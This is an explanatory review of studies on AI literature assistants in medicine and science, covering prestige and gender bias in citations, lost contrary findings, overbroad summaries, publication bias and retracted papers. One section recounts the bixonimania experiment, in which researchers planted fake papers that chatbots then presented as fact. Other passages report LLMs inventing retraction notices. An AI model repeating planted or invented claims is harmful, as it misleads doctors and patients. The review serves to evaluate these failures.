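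The strongest LLMs in the test were less sensitive to prestige. Recommendations changed in 22.4% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 63.2% for Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude chose papers with inflated records more often than chance. All the questions were about computer science, so the effect of a famous medical journal's name could be larger or smaller.

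LLMs can also converge on the same papers when they are given no sign of prestige. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on a technique for training small AI models from larger ones. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented author names, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the LLM received 30 randomly drawn papers and could cite at most ten.

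Depending on the LLM, the 12 papers it cited most received 23.3–30.2% of its citations, compared with 15.6% for random picks. The most-cited papers were largely the same across LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tended to be about core methods and theory rather than applications. When researchers paired the titles and abstracts with different author names and years, the LLMs still preferred the same titles and abstracts.

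Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were no more concentrated than random picks. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' shared preference reflects more than the relevance any competent reader would recognise. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the experts' choices showed no detectable stable preference. The experts may have found the papers equally suitable, or not read every abstract closely. LLMs can also agree for good reason. If one dust mite trial had 1,000 patients and another had 14, every careful reader should prefer the larger one.

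### Gender, country and personal networks

Human citation habits disadvantage some groups. For example, women's papers receive fewer citations in total than men's. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested whether LLMs add to this disadvantage. The study took 660 papers from 22 fields, replaced only the author names on their references with clearly male or clearly female ones, and asked four LLMs to pick the ten most relevant references from lists of 20 to 48.

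GPT-4o chose papers with male author names more often than expected whenever one gender outnumbered the other. GPT-4o-mini and two Claude models showed no consistent gender preference in the same comparisons. But when men were the majority in lists of 30 or more, every LLM except GPT-4o-mini picked men's papers more often than their share of the list would predict. The LLMs generally picked women's papers in proportion to their share when women were the majority.

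None of the four LLMs showed a significant gender difference when the list contained equal numbers of men and women. This is puzzling for GPT-4o, because a simple preference for men should also appear in a balanced list. Real lists are rarely balanced, so the bias could still matter in practice, but the results do not support a general claim that LLMs prefer male authors.

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three LLMs to name 50 important researchers in each of four AI fields, then compared the answers with lists they had compiled themselves. They found no evidence that the LLMs favored men, white researchers or people from developed countries. In an earlier version by Tian, Liu and Bu, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024), researchers from developing countries were slightly more common in the LLMs' lists, but the difference could be due to chance. Lists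 of 50 names are too short to rule out a moderate bias. The comparison lists were also mostly men, so the LLMs reproduced an existing imbalance.

The same study's findings on citation counts are sometimes hard to interpret. According to its abstract, LLMs tend to recommend papers with more citations, but in its results section the recommended papers average fewer citations than the comparison papers. The team had chosen the comparison papers partly for their high citation counts, so the LLMs' recommendations were unlikely to have more.

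LLMs favor a citing author's own circle less than people do. In the 10,000-paper test, GPT-4o suggested fewer of the authors' own earlier papers than the authors themselves had cited. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs rewrite citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and measured how closely the citing and cited authors were connected through co-authors. People often cited close contacts, especially to support a point, whereas the LLMs cited more distant researchers. The LLMs also cited older and more popular papers than people did, most noticeably when the citation was critical. An LLM could therefore help readers look beyond familiar colleagues, but mainly toward researchers who are already well known.

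### How concentration could feed on itself

When researchers cite a paper because a tool recommended it, those citations can raise the paper's later ranking, and the paper will also appear more often in the text used to train later LLMs. Sociologists call this tendency of recognised work to gain further recognition the Matthew effect, and it long predates AI.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the design of one widely used tool could matter. Two equally sound asthma trials, A and B, start with 110 and 100 citations, and each year 200 new papers cite one or the other. Half of the authors search for themselves and split evenly between the trials. The other half use the same AI tool and cite whichever trial it recommends.

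| How the tool recommends (illustration) | Trial A after five years | Trial B after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial equally often | 610 | 600 |
| In proportion to current citation counts | 618 | 592 |
| Always the trial with more citations | 860 | 350 |

If a tool always recommends the more-cited of two equally good trials, trial A's lead grows from 10 citations to 510. If the tool recommends the trials in proportion to their citations, the lead grows only to 26 and shrinks as a share of the total. The large gap appears only when the tool gives the leader more than its proportional share of recommendations, which can easily happen with a short list of top results. If half of the tool's users switched to another tool that always recommended trial B, each trial would gain 100 citations per year. Agreement among LLMs from different companies matters because it makes it less likely that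 another tool would offset the first one's preference.

The effect should be smaller in practice, because authors reject some recommendations and rankings depend on relevance as well as citations. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated 12 rounds, adding the papers LLMs wrote in each round to the pool for the next. Citations stayed more concentrated than random picks in every round. However, being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in a later list, so the simulation did not test the full feedback loop.

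### What authors who use LLMs cite

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who had started using LLMs to draft manuscripts cited more diverse work, including more books and more documents that were newer and less cited. If they had simply copied what LLMs remember, their reference lists should have shifted towards famous papers instead.

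The study does not establish that AI search caused the change. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, the team dated each author's adoption of LLMs from the first manuscript whose text showed statistical signs of LLM assistance. An author might use ChatGPT to polish the prose and still search PubMed as before. People who adopt new tools early may also read more widely. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) does link the finding to researchers who search with LLMs. It also reports that the team counted only references it could confirm as real, so fabricated titles cannot explain the added variety.

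These results are compatible with the tests of LLMs' memory. Algaba and colleagues compared an LLM's unaided suggestions with the references that authors chose, while Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors who used LLMs with those who did not. A tool with search can find recent papers that an LLM has barely memorized, and authors may skip suggested papers they already know in favor of unfamiliar ones. But even if individual authors read more widely, attention may not spread across more papers overall. If a tool directs a thousand authors to the same ten little-known papers, their reference lists will each become more varied but also more similar to one another.

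Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers produced 23.7–89.3% more papers after adopting LLMs, depending on their field and background. If that is right, LLM users supply a growing share of all citations, so what they cite matters more. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) responds to a formal comment on the study. The debate is about the productivity estimate and does not cover what LLM users cite.

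In another large study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues compared research that used AI with research that did not. The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, seems to show that AI narrows science, but it is not about literature search. According to Physics World, they analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six disciplines, including medicine, and identified almost 310,000 that used AI. Most of that period came before chatbots, when researchers would typically have used AI to analyse images or predict the properties of a material.

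The team mapped each paper's content to a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others. This suggests that researchers who use AI as a research method cluster on certain topics, perhaps because those topics have plenty of data. This result doesn't show whether people who search for papers with AI tools read or cite more narrowly.

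### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling an LLM to ignore prestige only partly works. In the test by Jinadu and colleagues, a strong instruction to judge papers solely by their abstracts reduced the share of recommendations that changed after the swap from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction not to consider fame or citation counts barely helped overall, and the share rose by 2.4–4.8 percentage points for the three strongest LLMs. In a separate study, Jiangen He found that instructions reduced gender and majority bias only modestly.

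A developer who checked only the LLMs' explanations would overestimate how well the instructions worked. Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige fell from 31.6% of explanations to 7.6%, a much steeper drop than in the recommendations.

Hiding authors, journals and citation counts would remove their direct influence, but Alemohammad and colleagues found that citations were still strongly concentrated without this information. Combining several LLMs helped only modestly. An equal mixture of all eleven left 72% of the excess overlap between reference lists, measured against random choice. The best mixture left about 55%, while the least concentrated LLM alone left about 60%.

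Longer lists may be a simpler remedy. When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the ten-citation limit in a pilot test, the LLMs cited 22–27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no more concentrated than random ones. Researchers can ask for every relevant study instead of the most important ones, though this doesn't help a doctor who wants only five papers.

Re-ranking for diversity would move some neglected papers up the list. Alemohammad and colleagues describe this kind of approach as untested, and the other experiments did not try it either. A version for clinicians would have to consider study results and designs as well as authors and journals, since ten papers from ten obscure journals can all report the same positive finding.

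## How disagreement and contrary results get lost

A minority finding is a result that differs from what most studies of a question report, such as a null trial (one that found no benefit) or an early sign of harm. An AI literature assistant can lose such a finding when it searches, selects papers or writes its summary.

Suppose eight equally weighted trials have tested an asthma treatment. Five report an effect of 0.30 standard deviations and three report no effect. (Standard deviations let researchers combine trials that measured symptoms on different scales.) The average effect is (5 × 0.30 + 3 × 0) / 8, or 0.19. If a tool misses the three null trials, the average becomes 0.30, which is 60% too high. Missing only one of them raises it to 0.21.

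A doctor who sees only the five trials that agree also has no reason to look further. Seeing all eight would make the doctor wonder why three found nothing, and the doctor may discover that patients in those three trials had milder asthma.

Even a tool that retrieves all eight trials can mislead if its summary only counts how many were positive. "Most trials found a benefit" is true because five of the eight did, regardless of how large each trial was. It would still be true if each null trial had three times the weight of each positive one, which would lower the average effect to 0.11.

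### When one contrary result should change practice

Trials of an effective treatment often disagree by chance. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. If eight such trials test a treatment that works as expected, there is only a 17% chance that all of them detect the benefit, and a 20% chance that three or more miss it. A single null trial among eight is therefore weak evidence against a treatment. Its result should be included when the trials are averaged, but it seldom justifies a change of practice.

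Trial size helps separate chance variation from real disagreement. If the true effect were the same everywhere and each trial in the example had 100 patients per group, the results would differ at least this much about 30% of the time. With 1,000 patients per group, they would almost never differ this much by chance. If they did differ this much in trials of that size, the treatment would probably work better in some patients or settings than in others, and a summary should describe who benefited instead of giving only an average.

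One contrary trial can outweigh several others if it is much larger, has a better design or measures an outcome that matters more to patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on placebo. Earlier evidence had correctly shown that the drugs steadied the heartbeat, but not that patients lived longer.

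Signs of serious harm deserve attention even when they come from only one trial. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case, so seven such trials without a case hardly contradict an eighth with two. An assistant that reports only the majority view would leave out those two cases. Yet a doctor may reasonably act on weaker evidence of a serious harm than of a small benefit, at least when another treatment is available.

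### LLMs write fewer critical citations

Authors often express disagreement through contrasting citations, which dispute the cited work, report a conflicting finding or set a rival approach against it. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues also examined whether LLMs do the same. They removed the citing sentence from 63,944 passages in the 2025 language-technology papers they studied, then asked the six LLMs to choose works to cite and write a new sentence. The LLMs received the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works to cite. Another LLM then classified the original and new sentences as supporting, contrasting or neutral.

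Contrasting citations made up 19% of those written by people, compared with 10.7–17.2% of those written by the LLMs. Five of the six LLMs also wrote more supporting citations than people did. When the LLMs replaced a contrasting sentence, the new sentence was also contrasting only 34.6–50.6% of the time. In one case, the original sentence reported that LLMs fail to make practical use of reasoning about other minds. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that LLMs can show this kind of reasoning.

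The LLMs replaced contrasting sentences with supporting ones in 12.5–31.1% of cases and did the reverse in only 3.6–7.6%. This difference suggests a bias toward support, because without one, mismatches should be about equally common in both directions. The low share of preserved criticism does not prove a bias by itself, since the LLMs never saw the original sentences and another person might also have filled the gaps differently.

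Liu and colleagues also had three people classify a small sample of 77 passages. By their majority labels, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions. The LLM judge's labels showed a steeper fall in the same passages, from 35% to 19%. The shift therefore seems real, but the main results may exaggerate its size.

Web search did not lead GPT-5.1 to write more contrasting citations. The team gave it live search for 599 gaps, chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting. With search, 10.2% of its citations were contrasting, compared with 10.9% without. Giving it the full paragraph and the paper's abstract also made little difference. An assistant might therefore find a critical paper and still not present it as criticism.

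The LLMs' choice of papers could hide disagreement too. People tended to choose recent, less famous work for contrasting citations, while the LLMs chose papers that were 1.6–3.3 years older on average. This age gap was wider than for the other types of citation, even among cited works from before 2024, so the LLMs' training dates don't fully explain it.

The popularity gap was widest for supporting citations. Among passages where the team could identify papers from every source, GPT-5.1's supporting citations went to papers cited 3.74 times as often as the ones people chose. This is consistent with the preference for famous papers that Algaba's group found. The study's abstract describes the gap as widest for contrasting citations, but its detailed results show the opposite.

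People also cited themselves or a direct co-author much more often than the LLMs did, in 7–10% of the cases that the team could trace, compared with at most 1.6% for the LLMs. It could trace co-author links for only about a quarter of the human citations, and for fewer of the LLMs'.

None of the papers was medical. In language technology, a contrasting citation often introduces a rival method that the new one outperforms, which is different from one trial contradicting another. Several of the LLMs, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by late 2026. The study gives reason to suspect that LLMs would soften medical disagreements, but only a test on medical papers could confirm it.

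### Summaries that claim more than the study found

Differences in scope often explain why two studies disagree. If a treatment helped children with severe asthma but not adults with mild asthma, both results could be right. When a summary omits the patients' ages and the severity of their disease, the results seem to contradict each other, or the treatment seems to work for asthma in general.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often LLMs broaden a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs, which covered 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three kinds of broad claim:

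- a statement about a whole category of people or things, without a number or a word such as "many"
- a result in the present tense, as if it held generally, instead of the past tense
- a recommendation to act

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for this group but left out the doses and the 26-week period.

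Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad claim. The summaries contained far more, and for most LLMs an explicit request to avoid inaccuracies made matters worse:

| LLM | Summaries with a broad claim, ordinary request | Summaries with a broad claim, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

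The researchers compared LLM summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The LLM summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad claim compared with the expert summaries. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

These rates overstate the number of harmful errors, because some of the changes hardly matter. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few doctors would act differently because of this difference.

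Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation may be too generous, since 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a broad claim, twice the share in the originals. With only 100 abstracts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Setting the LLM's temperature to zero, which makes its wording vary less, is a more promising remedy. This reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7, although many chatbots don't let users change the temperature.

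Studies of newer LLMs are more encouraging, but they used different tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about research on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything, although they omitted information. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarise an expert consensus on recovery from knee cartilage injuries, and their summaries did not differ significantly from those of human experts. But a consensus statement is an easy source because the experts who wrote it have already settled their disagreements. Neither study shows whether current LLMs still broaden the findings of individual trials.

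### How LLMs answer when studies conflict

LLMs can report conflicting results well. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* asked GPT-5 whether drugs that stimulate red blood cell production help patients exercise. It correctly answered that large randomised trials had found longer exercise times but no improvement in walking distance. It did worse when the evidence was weak. Asked about an operation to fix the shoulder blade in muscular dystrophy, it noted that no randomised trials existed but still answered that the operation improved arm function. It also sometimes confused evidence of no benefit with a lack of evidence, which could lead a doctor to dismiss a treatment that nobody has tested properly.

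In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang and colleagues found that eight LLMs recognised unresolved conflicts between abstracts only 50.6% of the time. They also asked the models questions about 780 such conflicts, told them the type of conflict, and instructed them to choose the better-supported side. The models' answers matched the conclusion that human reviewers preferred in only 4.1–33.9% of cases.

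This apparent near-total failure is largely due to the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it did not take a side. In 69.2% of the wrong answers, the LLM stated no preferred conclusion. Only 1.5% of the wrong answers came mainly from misreading the evidence. A doctor who wants to know whether studies disagree could find an undecided answer useful. But the reviewers had kept only conflicts in which one side clearly had better support, for instance from a randomised trial, so an answer that treats both sides as equal gives the weaker studies too much credit.

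The newest LLMs in the test more often picked one side of a disagreement. Of Gemini 3.6 Flash's wrong answers, 41.9% were conclusions that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred. GPT-6.1 Terra ran without step-by-step reasoning and Gemini ran with very little, so both might do better in ordinary use.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 older LLMs the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about the results. The best LLM, DeepSeek V3, matched the review 62.4% of the time. As a group, the LLMs did worst when the reviewers had judged an effect to be uncertain, because they tended to commit to a definite answer. Instructing them to grade the quality of the evidence did not solve the problem.

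A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone. Several trials may each be too small to show a benefit but show one together, or the reviewers may distrust positive trials with poor methods. Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study agreed with the review and 41.2% of the time when none did. Part of this gap comes from how they measured agreement, because they counted a study as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 itself gave the review's answer after reading that study alone.

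*When Evidence Conflicts* found that source order had a large effect on the small LLMs it tested. Across 920 health questions, average accuracy was 82.5% when the web page with the correct answer came first and 71.4% when it came second. Swapping the pages changed 11.4–25.2% of the answers, depending on the LLM. The LLMs could answer only yes or no, so they could not report that the pages conflicted.

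An LLM is also unlikely to notice that a search has returned a one-sided set of papers. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked several LLMs to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the included studies. The best average score was 3.17 out of 5. When the team reversed the findings in every abstract, scores fell to about 1, because the LLMs repeated the false findings instead of questioning them. If LLMs accept evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, they probably won't question five genuine trials that all reach the same conclusion.

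Tools that do their own searching still leave out much of what a systematic review reports. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared their answers with Cochrane reviews. OpenEvidence's conclusions covered 51.7% of the facts in the reviews, and the reviews supported 59.8% of the facts in its conclusions. Facts that the reviews didn't support may still be correct, since they could have come from newer studies. These averages don't show whether contrary findings were left out more often than others.

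Guidelines can conflict too, especially for patients with several diseases. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* tested nine LLMs on 76 invented patients whose conditions required incompatible diets. The need for review was greatest when the LLM had to resolve a conflict, though fewer than 8% of the answers from the GPT and Claude models contained a clinical hazard.

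### Trials that no search can find

Trials with null results are more likely than positive ones to remain unpublished. Researchers may not write them up, and editors may reject them. This publication bias affects every way of reading the literature, including a careful systematic review. It affects an AI tool through both the papers the tool searches and the text used to train its LLM, since both consist largely of what people chose to publish.

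Suppose researchers had actually run ten trials of the asthma treatment, and two more null trials were never published:

| Trials behind the answer | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All ten trials | 0.15 |
| The eight published trials | 0.19 |
| The five positive trials | 0.30 |

A better search could bring the answer down from 0.30 to 0.19, but not to 0.15.

The distortion can be much worse when publication depends on the result. If the true effect were 0.15, every trial had 100 patients per group, and journals accepted only trials with a statistically significant benefit, fewer than one trial in five would be published. Chance would have exaggerated the effect in most of these, and their average would be about 0.35, more than twice the true effect. An assistant that found every published trial and summarised it perfectly would still report this exaggerated benefit and say that all the trials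 agreed.

Published papers can also make a null result look positive. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an analysis of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. About 60% of their abstracts contained spin, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Spin can mislead experts and is a particular risk for tools that can read only the abstract.

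LLMs might help detect spin, because they can compare a trial's stated aim with its results. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, OpenAI's o1 classified 250 cancer trials as positive or negative. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 when it was given only the abstract's conclusions and 0.98 with the methods and results added. Most of these abstracts may have been straightforward, so the scores don't show how well o1 would do on misleading ones.

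Trial registries can expose part of this gap, because researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its result. Even an entry that shows only that a trial took place is useful. If an assistant reported that researchers had registered ten trials of the asthma treatment and published eight, the doctor would know that 0.19 might be too high.

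## False and retracted papers: the bixonimania experiment

An AI literature assistant can summarise a paper accurately and still mislead the reader if the paper itself is false. The assistant could check a database for retractions, but if nobody has exposed the paper yet, it would have to spot the problem from the text. A Swedish team tested chatbots on this harder task by inventing a disease called bixonimania.

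### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had the idea for the experiment while teaching students where LLMs get their training data. She wanted a clear case that would leave "breadcrumbs throughout the whole system", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Her team made up bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes and darkens the skin around them.

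The team posted two articles about the disease on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. It then submitted two papers to Preprints.org, a server where researchers post work before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) appeared there on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 6 May.

Anyone who read the papers could have spotted the hoax. The name "bixonimania" ends in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The acknowledgements included a professor at Starfleet Academy, the listed funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

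Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. *Bixonimania*, in the newsletter aicentral, also names Perplexity. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

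The false papers also reached the medical literature. A 2024 study in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the preprints as evidence of an emerging condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. *Nature* published its account of the experiment on 7 April, and Preprints.org withdrew both preprints three days later, almost two years after posting them. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references and never read the papers. That may have happened with the *Cureus* study, but the citation would look the same if the researchers had copied it from an ordinary search result.

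ChatGPT could still bring up bixonimania in 2025 when a user described the symptoms. After the *Nature* article, several chatbots began to give correct answers. But a search for the name now returns articles about the hoax, so these answers don't show that newer LLMs are better at spotting fakes.

### What the demonstration can show

The experiment had no control condition, so it cannot show how often chatbots repeat false papers or whether some do so less often than others. In a controlled version, researchers could invent ten diseases, plant papers about five and ask chatbots the same questions about all ten. Without that comparison, some answers are hard to interpret, because an LLM may describe any plausible-sounding disease that a user names. Answers that mentioned bixonimania when the user had not are stronger evidence, because a chatbot could hardly have produced that name unless it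 had found the planted texts.

The dates also suggest that the chatbots found this material through live web searches. Copilot described the disease in April 2024, a few weeks after the blog articles and at most four days after the first preprint. That was almost certainly too soon for the material to have been in its training data, because developers need months to train and release an LLM. Osmanovic Thunström had set out to show how training data shapes answers, and according to aicentral she expected the obvious signs that the preprints were fake to keep them out of that data. The early answers are better evidence of how search tools treat any page on the right subject as a source.

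Some retellings exaggerate the result. A widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. Aicentral explains that the number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

Planting false medical papers also raises an ethical problem. The team kept the risk low by choosing a minor complaint and filling the papers with jokes. These precautions protected people who opened the papers, but not someone with sore eyes who asked a chatbot and read only that the condition was rare. That person might worry for no reason or, worse, blame a screen for an infection that needs treatment. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as having caused harm, though it identifies no patient who was harmed.

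In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. The first chatbot answers and the *Cureus* paper date from 2024, so the team could have withdrawn the preprints much earlier and kept its main results.

### What LLMs know about retractions

A retracted paper, unlike a fresh hoax, has a problem that someone has already found and announced, but an LLM answering from memory can account for the retraction only if its training text mentioned it. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training LLMs, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a sample of these, the collection contained no mention of the retraction. Almost half (48%) of the retracted health and biology papers were in peS2o, a higher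 share than in other fields.

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) tested whether an LLM would mention such problems unprompted. They chose 217 papers that had drawn a lot of online attention. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and the others had attracted serious concerns. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 rated the paper close to "internationally excellent" or better.

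That test did not show whether the LLM lacked information about the retractions or had it and failed to mention it. To find out, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three LLMs that anyone can download and run offline. He used the 161 papers from the same set that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough for news of the retractions to have reached the training data. He gave each LLM the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it, why, and what the notice said.

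| LLM | Retractions recognised (of 161) | Retracted papers described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

These were famous papers, so the LLMs would probably do worse on ordinary ones. The LLMs did have some real knowledge, since all three recognised the same 14 retractions, and independent guesses at these rates would have produced fewer than one such match on average. For 125 papers, none of the three recognised the retraction. The LLMs often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were about the wording.

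Even when an LLM correctly identified a paper as retracted, it often gave the wrong reasons for the retraction. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data and poor reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper instead misdescribed where the materials came from, how the researchers made the measurements and how they processed the data.

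Thelwall also tested the LLMs on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The LLMs wrongly declared an article retracted 55 times when they received the full text and 28 times when they received only the title and abstract. Some of these answers included a detailed but invented retraction notice. The error rate was about 0.1% or lower among usable answers, but when the LLMs received full texts, nearly half of their answers were missing or in the wrong format.

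Because retractions are rare, false alarms could still outnumber correct warnings, as they could for software that checks references. Suppose journals have retracted 20 of 10,000 papers. An LLM that recognised 18% of retractions and made false claims at the rate Thelwall found for titles and abstracts would correctly flag about four papers and wrongly flag about six. It could not make up for missing knowledge by looking for mistakes either. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors in their methods, it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in each journal.

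The MDPI articles were also much less controversial than the retracted ones, so the test could not show whether LLMs wrongly flag valid papers by discredited authors. Metze and colleagues tested this in 2025, as Retraction Watch reports in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation. Three months later, some chatbots answered more vaguely, for example that a paper was "worth double-checking".

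### Where a retraction notice gets lost

A tool that searches doesn't have to remember retractions, but the information passes through several hands before it reaches a reader:

1. The journal publishes a notice, marks the paper and updates the record it keeps with Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for publishers.
2. PubMed and the Retraction Watch database, which its staff maintain by hand, record the retraction.
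3. General indexes such as OpenAlex add it to their own entries.
4. The company behind an AI tool copies one or more of these indexes.
5. The tool passes the retraction status to the LLM along with the text, and the LLM mentions it in the answer.

The early steps usually work for papers in well-run journals. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* followed a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted in May 2025 and found it correctly marked on the publisher's site and in PubMed. The indexes also flag most retractions, at least older ones. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex, which flagged 392 as retracted.

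Publishers don't all mark papers the same way, however. According to experts interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), journals use a mixture of labels, such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for many different reasons. Unmarked copies of a paper may also remain on preprint servers and personal websites. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not call even its database comprehensive, because accurate entries require so much manual work.

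A warning in the title is more likely to survive this copying. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) says that in August 2023 the server began adding "Withdrawn:" to the title data of withdrawn preprints so that readers would see it in other search tools and indexes. Thelwall's MDPI sample accidentally included three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When given the full texts, the three LLMs recognised these retractions in eight of nine answers.

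AI assistants can fail to report a retraction even when it has been recorded. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay found that scite's ordinary search marked a paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the same paper without a warning. Undermind missed one retraction and reported another, apparently because only the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title data it received.

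Gracia's work on European Union law suggests that passing on the retraction label would help a great deal. He showed five LLMs the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and a label, the four larger LLMs chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. The labelled prompt practically gave the answer, but a retraction label would be just as plain.

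Uploaded files bypass the whole chain. Tay gave OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM a PDF of a retracted paper and asked for a summary. None flagged the retraction, even when the file had a large "RETRACTED" stamp across its pages. The tools could have read the paper's DOI and looked up its status, as Tay recommends.

### Tests of tools that search

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers.

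Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers OpenAlex marks as retracted and that it was still working on combining other sources of retraction data. If that filter was already running in June, it missed five papers. Ai2 said its tool did not detect or remove retracted papers automatically.

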